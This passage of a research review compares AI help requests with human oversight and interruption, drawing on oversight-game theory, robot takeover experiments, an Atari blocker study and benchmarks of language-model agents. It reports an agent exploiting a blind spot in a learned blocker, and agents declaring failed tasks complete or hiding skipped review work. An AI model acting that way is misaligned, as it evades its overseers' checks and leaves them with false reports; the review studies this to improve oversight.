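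Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations occur in practice. They assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round, and that the agent and the human use the best pair of policies, which can be very hard to compute. The payoffs may also leave out some of what she wants. For example, if she would mind the agent disabling its switch to run legacy code, that policy is worth less to her than 7/4.

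### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a layer of control around an agent whose existing policy stays fixed. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee* the agent.

| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
|---|---|---|
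| The agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overseeing has no effect when the agent plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an agent to stop would be impractical or impossible, and to isolate the agent's own reasons for deferring. "Oversee" therefore means being ready to answer a help request. The model contains no interruptions, so all its guarantees depend on the agent choosing to ask.

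Their first theorem has two conditions. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that there is a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever either player alone changes policy. Second, the part of the human's reward that the potential leaves out must not fall when the agent asks less often.

Under these conditions, if the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and nothing else changes, the switch doesn't lower the human's expected reward unless it lowers the agent's. For example, if the agent gains 3, the potential also rises by 3. If the human gains 1 more from having fewer questions to answer, she gains 4 in total. If she instead valued being asked at 5, she would lose 2 overall, but the second condition rules this out.

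The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Whatever benefits one then benefits the other, so the theorem adds little, and the hard part is choosing the right reward. The theorem is also about the agent's true expected reward, so an agent that underestimates a danger may switch to playing when this makes both sides worse off.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward that penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. It also assumes that the two players have at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, at least one has the lowest expected oversight penalty, and neither player can lower that penalty by changing policy alone, unless the change makes an unsafe action possible. The designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each situation, so a danger the designer didn't foresee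 gets no penalty.

The theorem shows that a safe arrangement exists, but not that the players will find it. The same rules also allow a very bad arrangement, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty, and each has an effect only when combined with the other. Neither player therefore has a reason to change first, however dangerous the actions are.

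### The lava and smart-lock experiments

Overman and Bayati's first experiment uses a small simulated grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route and then put lava in three places along that route. The simulated human can tell which moves lead into lava but doesn't know where the goal is, so when she intervenes, the agent makes a random safe move. The penalty is 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

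The two players learned separately by trial and error. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players' intervention rates fell from about half of the steps to 28.2%. They learned this by repeatedly entering the lava, the kind of learning an agent with a mentor is meant to avoid.

In a variant, only the agent is penalized for asking (0.05) and only the human for overseeing (0.5). The agent ended up asking on about 40% of steps and the human overseeing on about 32%, again with no unsafe moves. The theoretical guarantee is weak in this case. Overman and Bayati prove that when the players' rewards differ slightly and the agent benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the human's expected reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here κ is the most that either player's reward can differ from the shared part on one step, and γ is the weight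 given to a reward that comes one step later. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, or four times the penalty for entering lava.

The second experiment uses 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

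In one scenario, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. The agent could let in people who weren't invited (an 80% risk if nobody checks) or leave the guests with permanent access (a 75% risk). Each mistake subtracts 40 points, completing the task adds 30, and asking and overseeing subtract 3 each. An agent that never asks scores an average of 30 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. Asking and overseeing at every step gives about −18. Overman and Bayati put the value of asking only at the two risky steps at about +21. Counting the penalties for both players at both steps lowers that to between 10 and 13, which is still clearly the best of the three.

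Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4.

| | Agent asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Before training, both models already chose to ask or oversee at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of what they learned was when not to. Their instructions were to choose oversight for ambiguous or risky actions. In the smart-lock scenario, the description of the second risky step mentioned that the user had given no end time. The agent had to learn that the missing end time was worth asking about, but it didn't have to notice by itself that it was missing. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about confident errors.

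In the lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati warn that people who are asked too many questions stop giving useful answers. Their model represents this effect only as a fixed penalty per question.

### A robot that knows the danger and doesn't ask

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the agent still chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, but each knows something the other doesn't. The agent knows how good its proposed action is, and the human knows how much she values each possible outcome. An action never changes the situation in later rounds.

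Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator can't see this. With a damaged bracket, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, which she values at −1,000, and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item, which she values at −700. The grasp is then worth −840 on average. With a sound bracket, it is worth +430.

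The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If the robot asked, she would let it go ahead, as long as she didn't treat the question itself as evidence of danger. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

The robot knows that the grasp is dangerous, so it isn't making a confident error. It also shares the operator's goals. The four cases in the first section don't cover this possibility because they assume that an agent in doubt asks a person and gets a good answer.

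### Making a request credible

The problem disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator values the grasp at −840 instead of +49, so she stops it. Tong calls such a request *credible*.

The robot still has to decide whether the question is worth asking, because it doesn't know what the operator wants. It thinks she is equally likely to be the type who would stop a hazardous grasp or the type who would want it anyway. She is in fact the first type. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since hazards occur 30% of the time, the average gain over all grasps is 96.

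In general, the robot should ask about a hazard if the chance that the human would want to stop it is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. But how common they are matters a great deal if she ignores what a request means, because she then oversees only if she already thinks a hazard is more than about 34% likely. Whenever her estimate is lower, the robot lets avoidable harm happen.

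A request can still be persuasive even if the robot sometimes asks before a safe grasp. By Tong's numbers, if hazards occur 30% of the time, the operator should still stop the grasp when asked, even if the robot also asks before 83% of safe grasps. If hazards occurred only 1% of the time, the robot could ask before no more than about 2% of safe grasps. Above that rate, a request would leave her estimated probability of a hazard below 34%.

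This may partly explain why people approve so many permission prompts. If an approval gate stops an agent before every command, safe or dangerous, the prompt is no evidence of danger. Unlike Tong's robot, an agent that asks in words can also explain what it has found, although the person still has to understand and believe the explanation.

When requests have no agreed meaning, the operator can still learn from what happens. In Tong's example, a single hazardous grasp is enough to raise the operator's estimate of the danger above her threshold. She usually sees a toppled stack or a dropped item, and even the mildest outcome raises her estimate from 30% to about 46%.

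Learning this way is much slower when outcomes are less revealing. Tong shows that the average number of harmful actions needed is at least the log-odds distance from the human's initial estimate to her threshold, divided by the average evidence from each outcome. If she initially puts the probability of a hazard at 1%, and each outcome typically multiplies the odds of a hazard by about 1.1, she would need to see at least 39 harmful actions on average before she started to oversee.

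The robot can speed this up by asking, even though she will let the current grasp go ahead. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she takes the request into account from the next round on, so only one harmful action gets through. Tong proves that asking this way is better than never asking, provided the robot thinks it likely enough that she would want to stop hazardous actions. The best way to combine asking with learning from outcomes is still an open problem.

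### What an override during play would change

None of the three papers works out what would happen if the human could stop an agent that hasn't asked. The answers below are this report's own, based on the models' rules and payoffs. They assume that the human can stop the action before it has any effect.

In the first file-deletion game, an override helps a human who knows when the agent asks. If the agent starts running code without asking, she can tell it is legacy code, so she stops it on version 2.0 and allows it on version 1.0. This raises the average result from 7/4 to 2. If she follows her usual rule instead, she stops the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The average then falls back to 1, which is worse than the 7/4 achieved without the override.

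If the human could override the agent in the Oversight Game, her choice alone would determine whether an action went ahead, so the agent could avoid the penalty for asking by never asking. The bad arrangement in which nobody oversees would also become unstable, because the human could prevent harm without waiting to be asked. Both theorems would still hold, since neither proof uses the rule against overrides.

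The experiments could also have had safe results without any help requests. The simulated human saw the same situation as the agent at every step and chose to oversee at 99.8% of the risky ones. If a real person missed some risky steps, requests would help by showing her when to look. The Oversight Game leaves out this benefit because the human chooses whether to oversee before she knows whether the agent has asked for help.

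In Tong's warehouse, an override wouldn't prevent the accident, because the operator still values the grasp at +49 and has no reason to stop it. If she thought hazards were 40% likely, she would value it at −78 and stop every grasp, including the safe ones, so the average result would be 0. With credible requests and no override, the average for this operator would be 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 100 = 218.

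An override would help her if she could see the load begin to shift while the robot was still reaching for it. None of the three models includes information that arrives during an action, although interruptions often depend on it. The developer who stops a deletion when a live folder's name appears in the log didn't know of the danger when the deletion began.

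## Experiments on takeovers requested by robots and takeovers started by humans

When a person teaches a robot by example, the person can take over when the robot goes wrong, or the robot can ask the person to take over. Researchers can train the same robot on the same task in both ways, so this is one of the few fields that compare the two kinds of takeover directly.

In *imitation learning*, a person steers the robot through a task a few dozen times and a program learns to copy the actions. The program makes small mistakes that take the robot into positions the person never demonstrated, where it makes bigger ones. Researchers therefore let the robot try the task, have a person take over when it struggles, and add the person's corrections to the training data. A takeover is *human-gated* if the person decides when it starts and *robot-gated* if the robot does. Human-gated takeovers correspond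 to interruptions and robot-gated ones to help requests, except that the person steers the robot for a while instead of only approving or stopping an action.

The experiments measure success in two ways: how often the robot completes the task with help available, and how often it does so alone after training. They also count the switches from robot to human control. For the supervisor's effort, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use the formula

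effort = switches × (delay per switch + human actions per takeover).

The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching, which is the main burden of human-gated training.

### Asking when a situation is new or risky

ThriftyDAgger is a robot-gated method. Its robot asks for help in either of two cases:

- The situation is novel. Five neural networks, each of which learned from a different sample of the demonstrations, propose an action, and their proposals differ widely.
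- The situation is risky. Another network estimates a low probability that the robot will complete the task from here. This can happen in a familiar place, for example when a ring is wedged against the cylinder it should slide over.

The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the program adjusts its thresholds to match. The novelty test is a rough, practical version of the detector of unfamiliar situations that Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs.

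In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots placing rings over cylinders. They tried four methods for 350 time steps each. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With the human-gated method, they had no game and watched all three robots on video.

| Method | Who starts takeovers | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
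|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | The robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | The robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than the human-gated ones, and participants found the method less demanding and less frustrating. But the experiment's design favours requests. It is hard to watch three robots at once, especially while steering one of them, whereas requests wait in a queue. The card game also makes free time useful, and participants get free time only with robots that request help. The game can't explain why the human-gated robots completed fewer tasks, though, because the participants supervising them had no game to distract them.

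Robot requests alone were not enough either. LazyDAgger only matched the human-gated method, and SafeDAgger did worse while requesting help more than twice as often. Both request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's, even when the difference doesn't matter.

With only one robot to supervise, the results look quite different.

| Task | Success during training, human-gated | Success during training, ThriftyDAgger | Success alone afterwards, human-gated | Success alone afterwards, ThriftyDAgger |
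|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on cylinder (simulated) | 83 of 83 | 76 of 86 | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Block stacking (simulated) | 124 of 125 | 111 of 120 | 56 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Cable routing (surgical robot) | 20 of 20 | 19 of 21 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Across the three tasks, 1 of 228 attempts failed when a person was watching and 21 of 227 failed when the robot had to ask for help. In some of those 21, the robot may have been confidently wrong and never asked. In others, it may have asked too late, or time may have run out. For someone who mainly wants to prevent failures while the robot is working, this is strong evidence for watching.

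ThriftyDAgger's robot did better alone than the human-gated robot on two of the three tasks, but it also had more human corrections to learn from. In the ring task, it received 4,153 corrective actions during training, compared with 1,705 for the human-gated robot. Its takeovers were fewer but much longer. By the effort formula, they burdened the person less only if each switch caused a delay of more than about 38 time steps.

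### A car that turns suddenly

A robot's measured uncertainty can stay low in a danger that is obvious to an onlooker. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. The car ahead suddenly turns right, and the supervisor sees that the robot needs help. The robot doesn't ask for it, because it measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree about the next action, and their disagreement stays below the threshold for asking. The robot is confident but wrong. Networks that learned from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake.

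The signal also errs in the other direction. Later in training, it triggers a request on a curve that the robot already handles well.

Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, learns when to ask from the supervisor's takeovers:

1. The supervisor watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary.
2. A network learns to score actions. The supervisor's action gets −1, and the robot's action in the same situation gets +1 if it is clearly different.
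3. The network passes high scores back to the situations that led up to them, so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake.
4. The robot asks when its proposed action scores higher than about 95% of those in its own past driving. The supervisor then drives until the two agree again.

As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ from the supervisor's, so the scores fall. Without the third step, the trained robot completed 57% of its test drives, compared with 82% with it.

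| | AIM | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger (human-gated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone, driving | 82% | 58% | 61% |
| Success alone, finding a way through four rooms | 63% | 42% | 20% |

No people took part in these experiments. The supervisors were neural networks, and the one for driving succeeded 84% of the time itself.

The comparison with human-gated training also depends on how Cai and colleagues count the supervisor's effort. Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. In human-gated training, every step the supervisor watched counted, so training ended after 2,000 steps of driving, 900 of them under the supervisor's control. With AIM, only steps under the supervisor's control counted, so the robot drove for 7,700 steps and received about 1,900 steps of correction. This way of counting is reasonable if attention is scarce, but the comparison doesn't show that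 the robot picked better moments to hand over.

In another test, which bears more directly on that question, they trained new robots only on the corrections that each method had collected. The corrections from AIM were about as useful as those from PVP, a second human-gated method. So a robot can apparently learn to ask for help at roughly the moments when its supervisor would have stepped in.

The robot can therefore also pick up its supervisor's blind spots. If the supervisor overlooks a danger, there is no takeover, so the robot gets no example from which to learn to ask about it. This training could reduce the number of requests while making the robot and supervisor more likely to miss the same errors.

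Real supervisors are also less reliable than these programs. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections.

### Newer rules for asking

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the timing of requests. One experiment varied only the moment of takeover and kept the amount of corrective data the same. The trained robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had taken over at step 80. When a takeover comes too early, most of the expert's effort goes to things the robot can already do, and when it comes too late, the expert misses the part the robot needs to learn.

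The robot asks for help when its internal signals differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then adjusts this threshold according to what the expert does. It asks sooner next time if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and later if the expert does what the robot would have done anyway.

With equal amounts of corrective data, this method beat human-gated training in 14 of 15 simulated settings, with an average success rate of 70% versus 47%. But the "human" was a program that took over only after a failure had begun, so the result shows the advantage over a supervisor who reacts late. Real supervisors may well react late too, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) says late takeovers are likely to be common. It adds that a delay makes it harder to tell which action was the mistake. TimelyDAgger also did better than human-gated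 training on a real robot that plugged in a cable, although Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 trials.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases requests for help on task progress rather than the robot's own uncertainty. A separate model estimates progress from video of the robot, and the system calls a person when progress drops sharply or stalls. It can therefore catch a robot that is failing confidently. On four real tasks with human operators, robots succeeded alone in 64% of trials on average after two rounds of training, against 53% with ThriftyDAgger. The study had no condition in which humans decided when to take over. Li and colleagues warn that their system asks for help only once a failure has begun to show, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse.

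*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) hands most corrections to other programs. One steers the robot back to a path that worked before, and another follows a plan written for the task. Across five real tasks, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% when an operator made the corrections, and average success was 90% instead of 84%. The robot received help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it automated. Although the system was designed to do without a supervisor, it kept a human override as a last resort for unsafe situations, which people used mostly early in training.

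### Blocking every catastrophic action

A failed attempt in these robot experiments usually means a dropped ring or a badly placed block. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while an agent learns by trial and error. They used three Atari games and treated certain events as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

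Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

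An earlier Blocker for Road Runner did much worse. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, it found that it could do this in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers went back through the 20,000 frames of human decisions, found mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained Blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths. The overseers had made the original mistakes even though they knew exactly what to look for and watched in slow motion.

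Punishing the agent without blocking it didn't work either. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept returning to them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about the penalty as it stopped making the mistake.

The labour required is the biggest obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × examples needed.

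For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Collecting examples takes longer with a better agent, which attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the agent had been that good from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate is at least a year.

They suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger, with an algorithm to call the person back. They point out that this algorithm must have no false negatives, so for every new kind of catastrophe it has to either block the action or make sure the person is watching. A help request can therefore safely relieve an overseer only if the agent makes no confident errors about catastrophes. The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person could still avert at the last moment.

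### Drivers who watched and did not act

Drivers who supervise automated cars also wait a long time for a rare error. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. The car steered and kept its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes, but the driver was responsible for supervising it. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automated car did not respond.

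Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and instructions explained the system's limits. Of the 76 drivers who received reminders or instructions, 21 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a supervisor has to understand the need to act, as well as see the threat. A system that checks only where people are looking would have rated these drivers as attentive.

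*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) tested nearly the same situation with a car that asked for help. The 33 drivers didn't have to supervise the car and could read or use their phones. The car asked them, 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, to take over. None of them crashed, whereas about nine would have at the earlier crash rate.

However, the request can't be the whole explanation, because another 15 drivers received no request and didn't crash either. They used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The danger apparently arose when the car did all the driving but the person remained responsible for it. Drivers coped well when they did part of the driving continuously, or when the car clearly signaled that they had to take over.

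The experimenters also knew where the obstacle was. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the "automated" car, and the request came before the obstacle was revealed. The experiment therefore shows the value of a timely request, but not whether a real automated car would make one. A later section covers public records of automated vehicles, which include unplanned failures.

The amount of notice drivers get before a takeover makes a large difference. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that drivers perform worse the less time they get. With each extra second of notice, drivers take over about 0.27 seconds later, which leaves them most of that second to deal with the hazard. In most of the simulator studies, the request came at the same moment as the hazard and left drivers about 7 seconds to respond. They had to put down what they were doing,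 find the wheel and understand the danger all at once.

When automation doesn't request a takeover, people respond more slowly to hazards, even if they are supposed to be supervising. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using the automation responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves. But when DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would fail, they took over sooner in those situations than when it failed unpredictably.

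### Applying these results to software agents

Like a driver after 30 faultless minutes, a developer whose coding agent has finished ten jobs without a mistake has good reason to expect the next action to be fine. If the driving results carry over, a list of the specific things that might go wrong, such as a folder that contains links, would help more than a reminder to keep watching the log.

The number of agents probably also matters. Someone running several coding agents at once resembles a participant with three robots, for whom well-timed requests worked much better than watching. For a single agent doing something important, the attempts with one robot suggest that watching prevents more failures. But a robot arm moves slowly and visibly, while a deletion command can destroy hundreds of files in a second. Interruption worked in the Atari games because the researchers slowed the games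 down and held each action until the person had judged it. Requiring approval for destructive commands would similarly give a person time to judge them before a coding agent could run them.

A coding agent can usually wait longer for an answer than a car can, and its request can include more information than a chime. The rules for asking are harder to transfer from robots to coding agents. These robots repeated one task many times, and a camera or a simulator could detect whether they had succeeded. A coding agent gets a different task each day and may make its worst error only once, which leaves few examples for a method like AIM to learn from. A monitor that tracks progress might also be misled. It could recognize a dropped ring as a setback but mistake the deletion of a developer's live files for fast progress on clearing the test folder.

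## Experiments with language-model agents

To test whether a language-model agent asks for help when it should, researchers usually take a task it can already do, remove something the agent needs, and give it someone to ask. A failure then mostly reflects poor judgment about asking, since the agent can do the rest of the task.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on vague versions of software tasks. The models had trouble telling vague instructions from complete ones, but getting information from the user improved their performance by up to 74% compared with working alone.

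### Gaps that the agent runs into

HiL-Bench, a benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, hides three to five gaps in each task. Some are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count quick pit stops. Others are ambiguities or contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south. A simulated colleague supplies the missing information if the agent's question targets it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Without the colleague, models completed at most 5% of tasks.

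| | Gaps the agent asked about | Questions that were irrelevant | Tasks completed with all information given | Tasks completed when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 23% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 59% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 61% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 27% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 36% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
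| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 35% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The drop in the last column is larger than the rate of asking alone would suggest, because the agent has to close every gap to complete a task. If an agent finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. It then has a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases.

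Newer models do much better. In the current ranking by Trinh and colleagues, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, while GPT-5.4 scores about 10. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks completed. They may not be fully comparable with the earlier results, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 in the ranking but originally scored 24.

Training may explain some of the gain. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each question about missing information and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on software tasks.

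But the agents in this benchmark usually discover a gap when it obstructs their work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent clearing a test folder full of links may meet no obstacle that would prompt it to ask, because the delete command works.

### Records that look complete

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and a set of records, but some records are out of date and some rules were never written down. For example, the records allow a vehicle to return at 11:40, but the requester knows it has to be back by 10:00.

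Software computes how much each hidden fact matters. It gives every plan a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The value of a fact is then

the smallest achievable value of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the answer has a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. In a candy-blending task, the records list the wrong price for two ingredients, and correcting either one lowers the best achievable profit. Correcting the price of glucose syrup doesn't change the best recipe, so that information has a value of 0 once the agent knows the other facts. Correcting the price of maltose changes the recipe, and that information has a value of 0.093.

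Many of the facts that affect the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that doesn't affect it. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about these facts more often than about their twins.

| | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Average loss when the agent had to ask | Average loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
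| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This small preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of those facts.

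GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56 in the HiL-Bench ranking but asked almost no questions here, despite instructions to ask before planning. The settings may have differed, but the comparison suggests that an agent that is good at asking about problems it encounters can still rarely question records that look fine.

These results might be better in practice, because the person in the experiments answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "Is anything different today?" therefore doesn't help the agent. Tang and colleagues chose this rule because a single general question could otherwise reveal everything. A real dispatcher would probably answer such a question, though people sometimes forget things until somebody mentions them.

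In the same study, 19 people played the person with the hidden facts in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could veto its plans. At first, 33% of the plans were impossible to carry out. After the participants had rejected bad plans and the agent had revised them up to twice, 8% were. However, the participants could see an automatic check of each plan against the true conditions, so they did not have to spot problems themselves. People without that check would let more bad plans through.

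### Needless questions and missing permission

An agent that asks more doesn't necessarily ask about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents carry out computer tasks for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Only 24% of all the questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned requirements the user had already stated and the rest concerned no requirement.

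Agents could sometimes answer their own questions by looking at what the user did before. *iPrefBench* (2026) therefore distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from a phone user's history and details that only the user knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the latter.

An agent may also have all the information it needs but lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking which of two files the user means from asking for permission to delete a file permanently. Three computer-science students labelled its 156 scenarios, and their majority labels included 71 where the agent should get approval, 69 where it should act and only 8 where it should ask for a missing fact. The benchmarks with hidden gaps mostly test the last of these.

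Explicit instructions strongly affect how often agents seek approval. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents sought approval in 78% of action tasks where the user had asked to review the action first, and in 16% of those where the user had told them to go ahead.

A final check before an irreversible step might catch some of these errors. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment that showed agents the last review page of a harmful task and asked them whether to submit or stop. Asking reduced harmful submissions by 5–12 percentage points compared with letting the agents continue from the same page, and it lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

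The check worked mainly when the evidence of harm was on the page, in which case agents chose to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks. When they had read the crucial fact several steps earlier, in the email with the request, they stopped in only 2–14%. So an agent can see the danger and still have no doubt when it acts. Repeating the relevant facts next to the submit button would probably help both the agent and anyone who has to approve the step.

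### Failures that agents report as successes

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 62% of the models' estimates for failed coding tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more. An agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would not have asked in any of these cases. Underconfidence was much rarer, with 11% of estimates for successful tasks below 30%.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was right, cut the share of confident estimates on failed tasks from 72% to 45%. But this change lowered the GPT model's confidence in good and bad code about equally. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed, so the drop didn't help predict failure.

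A second model may not help much as a supervisor, because models can be overconfident about the same tasks. Three models from different companies predicted, before work began, whether tasks would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Agents were also overconfident on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but 31% succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 65%, still more than double the success rate.

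Other studies look at what an agent does, since declaring a task finished implies confidence even if the agent gives no numerical estimate of it. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks.

| | Stronger agent (qwen3.7-plus) | Weaker agent (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 71 | 248 |
| Failed tasks that the agent declared complete | 64 | 118 |
| Times the agent declared failure | 0 | 142 |

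The stronger agent made fewer false claims in total, but it reported 90% of its failures as completed tasks, compared with 48% for the weaker one. The comparison covers only two agents, from different developers. If the pattern is general, better agents will leave people fewer errors to catch but will almost never ask for help with them.

Some false claims result from misleading evidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests agents on websites that the experimenters altered. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task done without checking the order. A person who saw only that message might have made the same mistake. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared at least 99% of such runs complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed.

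Agents also fail to report work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents skipped at least one of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. When they delegated parts of a review and the review was incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap 83–100% of the time, depending on the model. Training may cause this if a grader can't detect the gap and scores a report of full coverage higher than an honest account of partial coverage, but the study didn't test this.

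### Conformal thresholds

Biased confidence can still be useful if the bias is corrected. *Conformal prediction* corrects it by comparing the agent's confidence with past cases whose answers are known. KnowNo, a 2023 method, applied conformal prediction to help requests. An agent using KnowNo lists the things the user might mean and asks for help whenever the list has more than one item, according to Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026).

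As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 99 past tasks and knows the right interpretation of each. She wants the agent to rule out the right interpretation at most 5% of the time.

1. For each past task, the agent assigns a probability to every interpretation, and she records the probability of the right one.
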